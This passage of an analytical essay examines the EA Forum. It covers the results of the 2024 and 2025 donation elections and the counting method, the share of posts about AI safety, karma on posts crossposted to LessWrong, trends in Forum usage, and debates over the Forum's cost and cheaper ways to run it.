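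The 44 complete ballots came from only 9% of voters, and people who rank 39 charities are probably not typical. These ballots show that PauseAI US had determined opponents, but not how many other voters opposed it. In the election thread, people who ranked AI low mostly objected to the whole cause. One put people first, animals second and AI third, and another doubted that work to reduce existential risks was reliably beneficial.

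### Did the method eliminate the wrong charities?

A user called Jonathan B objected to the counting method because each round counts only the highest remaining choice on each ballot. If three similar charities split the first choices of a large group of voters, one of them could be eliminated early even if most voters preferred it to the charity that survives.

Transfers reduce this problem but don't remove it. The Arthropoda Foundation, which funds research on the welfare of insects and similar animals, competed with the Shrimp Welfare Project for many of the same voters. Jason observed during the 2024 election that Arthropoda was eliminated when it trailed the Shrimp Welfare Project by 31 votes to 46, and that about half of its votes then moved to the Shrimp Welfare Project. If Arthropoda had been ahead instead, it might have received the money.

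Jonathan B tested the objection on the 2024 ballots by comparing the charities in pairs, using all the preferences voters gave. The same three won. The Shrimp Welfare Project moved from third to first, but the result was close to a tie, with 50.3% of voters preferring it to Rethink Priorities and 50.9% preferring it to the Animal Welfare Fund. Jonathan B suggested dividing the money almost equally, which would have moved about $1,000 away from Rethink Priorities, most of it to the Shrimp Welfare Project.

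The recount also gives no sign that PauseAI US missed a prize because of the official method. The closest challengers in Jonathan B's summary were Wild Animal Initiative and The Humane League, another animal charity. PauseAI US was the first choice of many voters but appeared on fewer ballots than any other charity in the official top six, so a method that rewards broad support would probably have been worse for it.

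Another commenter replied that a donation election has different purposes from a political one, and that encouraging discussion and learning what the community prefers were probably more important than dividing a small fund. Jonathan B answered that counting everyone's preferences is still better than discarding some of them. That is true, and it matters more if the aim is to learn what people prefer. But the team published the anonymised ballots, so anyone can recount them using another method, as Jonathan B did. The organisers used the same method in 2025, but his recount can't show whether it worked equally well that year.

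### The 2025 election

The second election was smaller, with 314 voters and 44 donors. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) lists $6,693.75 for the Animal Welfare Fund and $4,259.66 each for the Shrimp Welfare Project and AMF. The total was just enough to earn users their choice of debate topic for 2026.

Voters had fewer AI organisations to choose from in 2025. *Meet the Candidates* (Tremlett and Valerie, 2025) listed 48 charities, three of them in the AI section: Apart Research, MATS and Forethought, which researches how to manage the arrival of very advanced AI. PauseAI US wasn't a candidate, so the result can't show whether its support had changed.

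None of the three won. At one stage the top six were Forethought, AMF, the Animal Welfare Fund, two other animal organisations and a residence in England for people working on EA projects. The voter who listed these six in the 2025 *Donation Election Discussion Thread* ranked Forethought below three of the others because they doubted that extra money for AI safety would do much good. Another voter chose Forethought and MATS because they thought AI might become powerful enough to overturn the assumptions behind every other cause.

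Tremlett also cancelled some votes after a user reported "vote brigading", in which an organisation mobilises supporters without trying to persuade them. The ranking changed only slightly. He blamed himself for not reminding the late-joining organisations of the rules.

### What the voters were choosing

Bergman thought the election could show Open Philanthropy that it was out of step with "consensus EA" by giving most of its marginal money to global health. A user called ethai objected that the voters were only the people who happened to be on the Forum during a two-week period, and that many were deliberately choosing charities that Open Philanthropy didn't fund. Jason didn't see the second point as a problem, since Bergman's claim was about marginal money.

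Jason was more worried about turnout, because some causes might be better at getting their supporters to vote. Cheng pointed out that the minimum account age kept out people who joined just to vote. Jason replied that it didn't keep out existing users who voted because an organisation had reminded them to, and he wanted to see the results for people with more than, say, 1,000 karma.

The choice of candidates limits what the results can show about AI. Animal charities made up 16 of the 39 candidates in 2024 and 18 of the 48 in 2025, while AI safety had six candidates in 2024 and three in 2025. Voters couldn't choose AI work at universities, companies or charities that hadn't entered, even if they thought it was the best. Some money for the winners might also have supported work related to AI. Rethink Priorities, for example, said that $60,000 would pay for a survey of Americans' views on whether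 AI systems might be sentient.

The votes are better evidence of where participants thought a small extra donation would help. Many reasoned in those terms. Rowe put three animal charities first partly because Open Philanthropy could no longer fund them, and Wagner worried that money for AMF would only replace money that Open Philanthropy would have given. But people may choose differently when the money is their own. Jason's ranking didn't match Jason's most recent donations, perhaps because it is easier to take risks, or to give something to everyone, with a shared fund.

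A cause can be very important and still need extra money less than other causes do. One voter in 2025 worked on reducing existential risk but gave to animal charities because AI safety and biosecurity seemed relatively well funded. That person's ballot counted as support for animal welfare in the election.

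## AI's share of discussion, and how much the Forum was used

Ordinary posts are better evidence of what users chose to write about than the debate weeks and elections, in which users answered the organisers' questions. In *EA EDA* (2024), the user JWS counted posts from 2023 by topic and found that the most common tag was "AI safety".

### Topics in 2023

On 6 May 2024 JWS downloaded every post on the Forum, kept those from 2023, and then downloaded the comments that people had made on them that year. For each topic tag, JWS added up the posts, the comments on those posts and the posts' karma. Seven of the main tags ranked as follows:

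| Topic tag | Rank by posts | Rank by comments | Rank by karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Building effective altruism | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Community | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Existential risk | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Cause prioritization | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health and development | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Animal welfare | 10 | below 10 | 8 |

In March 2023, AI safety became the tag with the most posts, and it stayed first for the rest of the year. JWS thought the likely reasons were the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Two tags ranked ahead of it in comments and karma, but both are about the EA movement itself, so AI safety ranked above every other specific cause on all three measures.

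The year was unusual because it began with the aftermath of FTX and several other scandals, which caused so much argument that the Forum team moved community posts off the front page. That decision may have made AI posts more prominent, regardless of what people wanted to read.

Most posts have several tags, so the categories overlap. A post on AI risk could count towards AI safety, existential risk and policy, and a post that mentioned AI only in passing could count as much as one entirely about it. The data also leave out anything users had deleted by May 2024. JWS warned against treating the Forum as a picture of the whole movement, since some influential people in EA hardly post. People can also offer a quick opinion about AI more easily than about the statistics of a nutrition trial, so AI may attract more discussion than its importance to users would suggest.

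The other main causes also gained share as AI posts increased. Animal welfare rose from 7.9% of posts near the start of 2023 to 13.9% at the end of the year, and global health rose from 9.9% to 14.7%. Giving Season and the decline in posts about the community may have contributed to both increases.

JWS hoped to continue the analysis through 2024, but nobody appears to have published a comparable count for that year or for 2025.

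### What people wrote about in 2024 and 2025

The nearest substitute comes from a 2025 fellowship project on using AI to support human reasoning, for which Matt Brooks and his colleagues collected the Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. Brooks grouped the posts by similarity and tracked how often people used particular words, but neither method extends JWS's count of tags.

Brooks found few notable trends in the keywords. The main exception was a rise in "soil", "nematode" and "mites", which came from discussions of the welfare of very small animals. In July 2025 "nematode" was more popular than "existential risk". Brooks suspected that people concerned with animal suffering were becoming more vocal as EA moved towards AI safety.

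The comparison alone is weak evidence about AI, because people can discuss AI risk at length without using the phrase "existential risk". A few prolific users can also skew a keyword count. Vasco Grilo, who often compares the cost-effectiveness of helping animals and humans, wrote 1,134 comments in the collection. Brooks ranked authors by the attention they received, using a network in which each comment linked the commenter to the post's author. Tremlett came first, as might be expected of the person who ran the events, but Grilo's score was 8.9 times that of Open Philanthropy, which came 37th.

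The project's account of AI discussion comes mostly from a language model's monthly summaries, which cover January to August 2025. AI appears in all eight. The January summary describes a widespread shift towards shorter "timelines" (forecasts of how soon very advanced AI will arrive). In March the main event was 80,000 Hours' decision to focus almost exclusively on AGI. In April some users expected AGI within three to five years, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, while others expected it to take decades. A popular post then urged both groups to move on, arguing that they already knew enough to act.

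In May there was wide discussion of a post about whether EA was losing its openness to different causes and turning into the AI safety movement. A detailed critique of the forecasting models behind *AI 2027* was among the most popular posts in June. According to the summary, short AI timelines had become a background assumption in discussions of other causes by July, for example in a post about what transformative AI would mean for animal welfare.

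These summaries are useful for finding posts and events, but they don't measure how much of the discussion was about AI. Brooks wanted a "vibey" account for people who had been away, and a summary written by a model can make a few prominent posts seem to represent the mood of the whole community. Even so, AI was not always the main story. February's summary opens with the freeze on US foreign aid, and the highest-rated post in August was about frog welfare.

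Alejandro Botas, who worked on the same project, had language models grade every fourth post since the start of 2024 for qualities such as reasoning and use of evidence. More capable models gave grades that matched karma more closely. Botas thought this suggested that the grades partly reflected real quality, but acknowledged that they might reflect something else that voters like.

### The same posts on LessWrong

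Authors can publish a post on the Forum and LessWrong at the same time, which makes it possible to compare the two audiences. AI has made up a much larger share of posts on LessWrong since 2022. According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), none of the site's core tags covered more than 30% of posts in 2021, but from April 2022 AI often filled almost the whole front page.

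Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, examined 189 posts that authors had shared between the sites from March to September 2025. Kniejski sorted them by topic and estimated how much karma a post would get on LessWrong for every 100 points it got on the Forum:

| Type of post | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 Forum karma |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety: risks, forecasts and scenarios | 71 | 151 |
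| AI safety: news and factual reports | 32 | 81 |
| AI safety: advice, jobs and calls to action | 31 | 97 |
| Comparing causes and maximising impact | 24 | 43 |
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 35 |

A point of karma may not mean the same thing on both sites, so the differences between topics matter more than the totals. Among posts with the same score on the Forum, those about AI risks or scenarios earned over four times as much karma on LessWrong as those about animals or biosecurity. Forum readers therefore seem relatively more interested in causes other than AI. But posts on productivity and rationality did best on LessWrong, so interest in AI isn't the only difference between the audiences.

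The estimates are rough because Kniejski's model assumes that a post with no karma on the Forum would get none on LessWrong, and because a few unusual posts had a large effect. One was 80,000 Hours' announcement of a YouTube channel about AI, which got 243 karma on the Forum and 54 on LessWrong. AI safety accounted for 134 of the 189 posts, or 71%, and only 11 covered other causes. All 189 were posts that their authors thought would suit LessWrong too, so the 71% doesn't measure AI's share of the Forum.

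### Was there too much about AI?

One newcomer found that at least six of the 11 threads on the Forum's front page were clearly about AI. The newcomer had read that EA had about ten areas of interest and asked whether the site was biased. Another user answered with the 2024 EA Survey, in which 31% of respondents named AI risk as their top cause and 29% named global poverty and health. A different way of averaging the answers put global poverty and health slightly ahead.

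By this comparison, AI had a larger share of the front page than of people's first choices. A single screenshot is weak evidence because the front page changes often and depends on votes and each user's settings. People also discuss causes they don't rank first. The user who cited the survey added that 86% to 96% of respondents were concerned about AI risk, which the newcomer found reassuring.

The causes people donate to may differ from the ones they post about. The most recent EA survey on donations that the same user could find was from 2020, when 62% of respondents said they gave to global health, 27% to animal welfare and 18% to AI and other long-term causes. The user suggested that even people worried about AI may not know where to donate, whereas global health has well-established recommendations. The survey is too old to show how EA members gave in 2024 and 2025.

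The newcomer, who had a background in cosmology, still thought AI was a fad and feared that the movement would suffer when the fad passed. JWS had a more limited objection, that it was risky for the movement to treat AI safety as overwhelmingly important. JWS wanted more variety in discussion, but had never accepted the story that EA was good when it bought bednets and went wrong when it turned to AI.

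A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* defended the concentration on AI. The commenter wished EA were large enough to spread its bets, but thought a movement with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year could reasonably commit them to a potentially enormous problem that nobody else was addressing effectively. The commenter also wanted people to be as open about their uncertainty as they had been before ChatGPT.

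After CEA's London conference in 2024, JWS also argued that EA no longer neglected AI safety. Another user replied that the amount of attention AI received at a conference couldn't settle this without an estimate of how much it deserved. If AI alignment deserved as much attention as climate change, for example, even an EA conference entirely about AI would not be enough. JWS accepted that the original claim had used the wrong measure. For the same reason, a count of posts can show that AI crowds the Forum's front page, but not that the coverage is excessive, because that depends on how serious the risk is and what more discussion would achieve.

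### How many people used the Forum

The Forum had 5,509 monthly users at its peak in November 2022 and 3,561 in November 2024, a fall of 35%. Will Aldred gave these figures in a comment on Cheng's January 2025 post. The peak followed publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and coincided with the collapse of FTX, so it was an unusually high starting point. Cheng noted that usage was still higher than in early 2022 but thought there was enough other evidence to be concerned.

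Usage fell for most of 2024 and then levelled off. In June 2025 Cheng reported that it had been fairly stable since January. Grilo preferred to measure hours of engagement, because they reflect both the number of users and how long each one spends on the site. He found that these had also been stable since mid-October 2024, at around 240 hours a day over the most recent six months.

Cheng concluded that drama drove engagement more than anything else, which fits JWS's record of 2023. Comments fell rapidly after the scandals at the start of that year. JWS linked surges in September and December to a dispute about Nonlinear, an organisation connected with EA, though peaks in the summer had no obvious cause.

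Technical work had much less effect than Cheng expected. In her July 2026 farewell post, she gave the example of a change she had been sure would work, which varied how quickly the front page replaced old posts according to how often a user visited. Making the site faster had also improved the figures less than the team hoped.

In October 2024 Cheng estimated that automatic audio versions of posts added about eight hours of engagement a day. By comparison, her own most successful post had received about 23 hours in total. The audio feature was one of the team's best by this measure, but eight hours is only about 3% of the daily total Grilo later reported.

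None of these totals are broken down by topic, so it's unclear from them whether AI brought readers in or drove them away. One of the few figures for a single topic is the 11.6% of engagement that went to posts for AI Welfare Debate Week, and it covers only that week, which Tremlett had promoted heavily.

### What the Forum cost

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and former regular on the Forum, thought the site had become bloated. Sempere (2023), in *Brief thoughts on CEA’s stewardship of the EA Forum*, put its cost at roughly $2 million a year and proposed going back to about one developer and one content person. He believed a simpler site would have done a better job for less money, and pointed to Hacker News, a technology forum with a plain design, three moderators and five million monthly users.

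Sempere considered how the spending might be justified. If the Forum had 500,000 visitors a year and recent improvements persuaded 1% of them, or 5,000 people, to stay involved in EA, the benefit would be $50 million at $10,000 per person. But he thought people often guess 1% when the true figure is closer to 0.01%, which would reduce the benefit to $500,000, well below the cost.

The argument resumed in March 2024 in the comments on *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (Sempere, 2024). John Salter divided the Forum's $2 million cost by 4,000 monthly users and got $500 per user. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this reasonable and compared it with Facebook's annual revenue of about $200 per US user. He also thought most readers weren't logged in, which would reduce the cost to between $50 and $100 per reader.

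A user called saulius then pointed out that about half of the traffic in CEA's chart came from logged-in users. Habryka looked at recent data and found about 40%, which would imply a cost of about $200 per reader if traffic is a fair guide to the number of people. Others objected to comparing one site's costs with another's revenue, and one commenter put Reddit's revenue at only about $20 per US user.

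David T made the more important objection, that the value of the whole Forum doesn't show whether the extra spending on software and curation was worthwhile. Habryka replied that the earlier EA Forum and the original LessWrong had shown what happens with little investment. He thought the earlier EA Forum would have had about a fifth of the usage, and that the original LessWrong had died completely. Jason thought the right budget was well above zero but significantly below $2 million.

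Cheng (2024) answered Sempere's original criticism that October in *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*. She explained that $2 million was the highest budget the Online Team had ever had, and that it covered more than the Forum. By then the budget was close to $1.6 million for six people, including about $960,000 for staff. She estimated that the team had spent 10% of its time on other projects over the previous three years, which left about $860,000 a year for Forum staff. The true figure was lower because some employees had chosen to take less than their full salary.

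Cheng agreed with Sempere that the important question was what additional spending achieved. The team had estimated the value of its last software engineer with a model containing more than 100 factors, and even the low end of the estimate's 90% confidence interval was above break-even. But colleagues at CEA didn't fully agree on the model. Cheng hadn't published it because removing private information would take too long, so outsiders couldn't check the strongest part of her case.

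By June 2025 Cheng estimated the Forum's staff cost at about $600,000 a year, plus some overhead. Grilo calculated a slightly lower yearly amount from the team's total budget and divided it by a year of engagement at 240 hours a day, which gave $6.17 per hour. He suspected that people would use the Forum much less if they had to pay that themselves, and concluded that the team should spend less time on it. By his estimate, CEA's introductory EA course cost $4.75 per hour of engagement, which he considered similar to the Forum's cost given the uncertainty.

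Aldred replied that the benefit of the Forum is the additional good that people do because of it, which could be worth far more than they would pay for it themselves. Using himself as an example, he assumed that his career would do at least $10 million worth of good over 40 years, or $1 million in four years. If the Forum had increased that $1 million by 20%, it had added $200,000. He had spent about 500 hours reading it, so each hour was worth $400, or about 65 times what that hour cost.

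Grilo answered that altruistic users should still compare an hour on the Forum with donating $6.17 to the best charity they know. If they expected the donation to do more good, they would want the team to spend less on getting people to use the Forum.

Aldred's figure depends heavily on two guesses, the $10 million and the 20%. He gave good reasons why the Forum as a whole could be worth its cost, but Grilo was asking whether the team should be smaller. The $6.17 doesn't resolve that question either, because it is an average, and halving the staff wouldn't necessarily halve the hours. Engagement held steady as the team shrank, which supports Sempere's and Grilo's view that the Forum could keep its readers with fewer staff, though it doesn't show that the quality of discussion would hold up.

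In the Forum's 2024 user survey, most respondents said that little or none of their time on the site would otherwise have gone to work. Cheng concluded that many people read the Forum during breaks instead of other media, which means they give up less by spending an hour there.

### Three cheaper options

In May 2025 Cheng published *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum*, based on a discussion at a team retreat. At the time the Forum took up about three of the team's five full-time positions.

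The mildest option was to maintain the site without building new features. Cheng considered this plausible but preferred to keep doing a small amount of carefully chosen engineering. She worried that good writers would leave for Substack, a newsletter platform, if the Forum fell too far behind.

A second possibility was to turn the Forum into a bulletin board where organisations posted news and jobs. The team would stop running events, looking for authors and encouraging discussion. Cheng expected readers to keep seeing announcements, but not proposals such as campaigning for a pause in AI development. She also thought the site would lose much of its ability to hold organisations to account.

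The cheapest option was to close the Forum and send everyone to the EA subreddit. Reddit would provide the software and perhaps new readers, but CEA would lose control of the site, along with separate agreement votes and custom events such as the donation election. People could also easily vote several times from different accounts. Cheng considered both this and the bulletin board very unlikely, because each would save about three salaries but risk destroying a community that would be hard to rebuild.

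One commenter doubted that the Forum would become a bulletin board if the team stepped back, since many people might keep posting research and discussing EA. Cheng thought it had already been moving towards being a bulletin board in 2024. She feared a cycle in which announcements displaced discussion, strong contributors left, and even fewer people found a reason to comment.

Lizka Vaintrob, the former head of the content team, agreed that the two more drastic options would be serious mistakes. She thought even a temporary pause would probably end the Forum, because contributors needed to trust that it would continue. If CEA could no longer commit to looking after the site, she wanted CEA to find another group that would. Cheng replied that nobody at CEA wanted to close the Forum or reduce moderation, but that the team had to justify new engineering work under the organisation's wider strategy.
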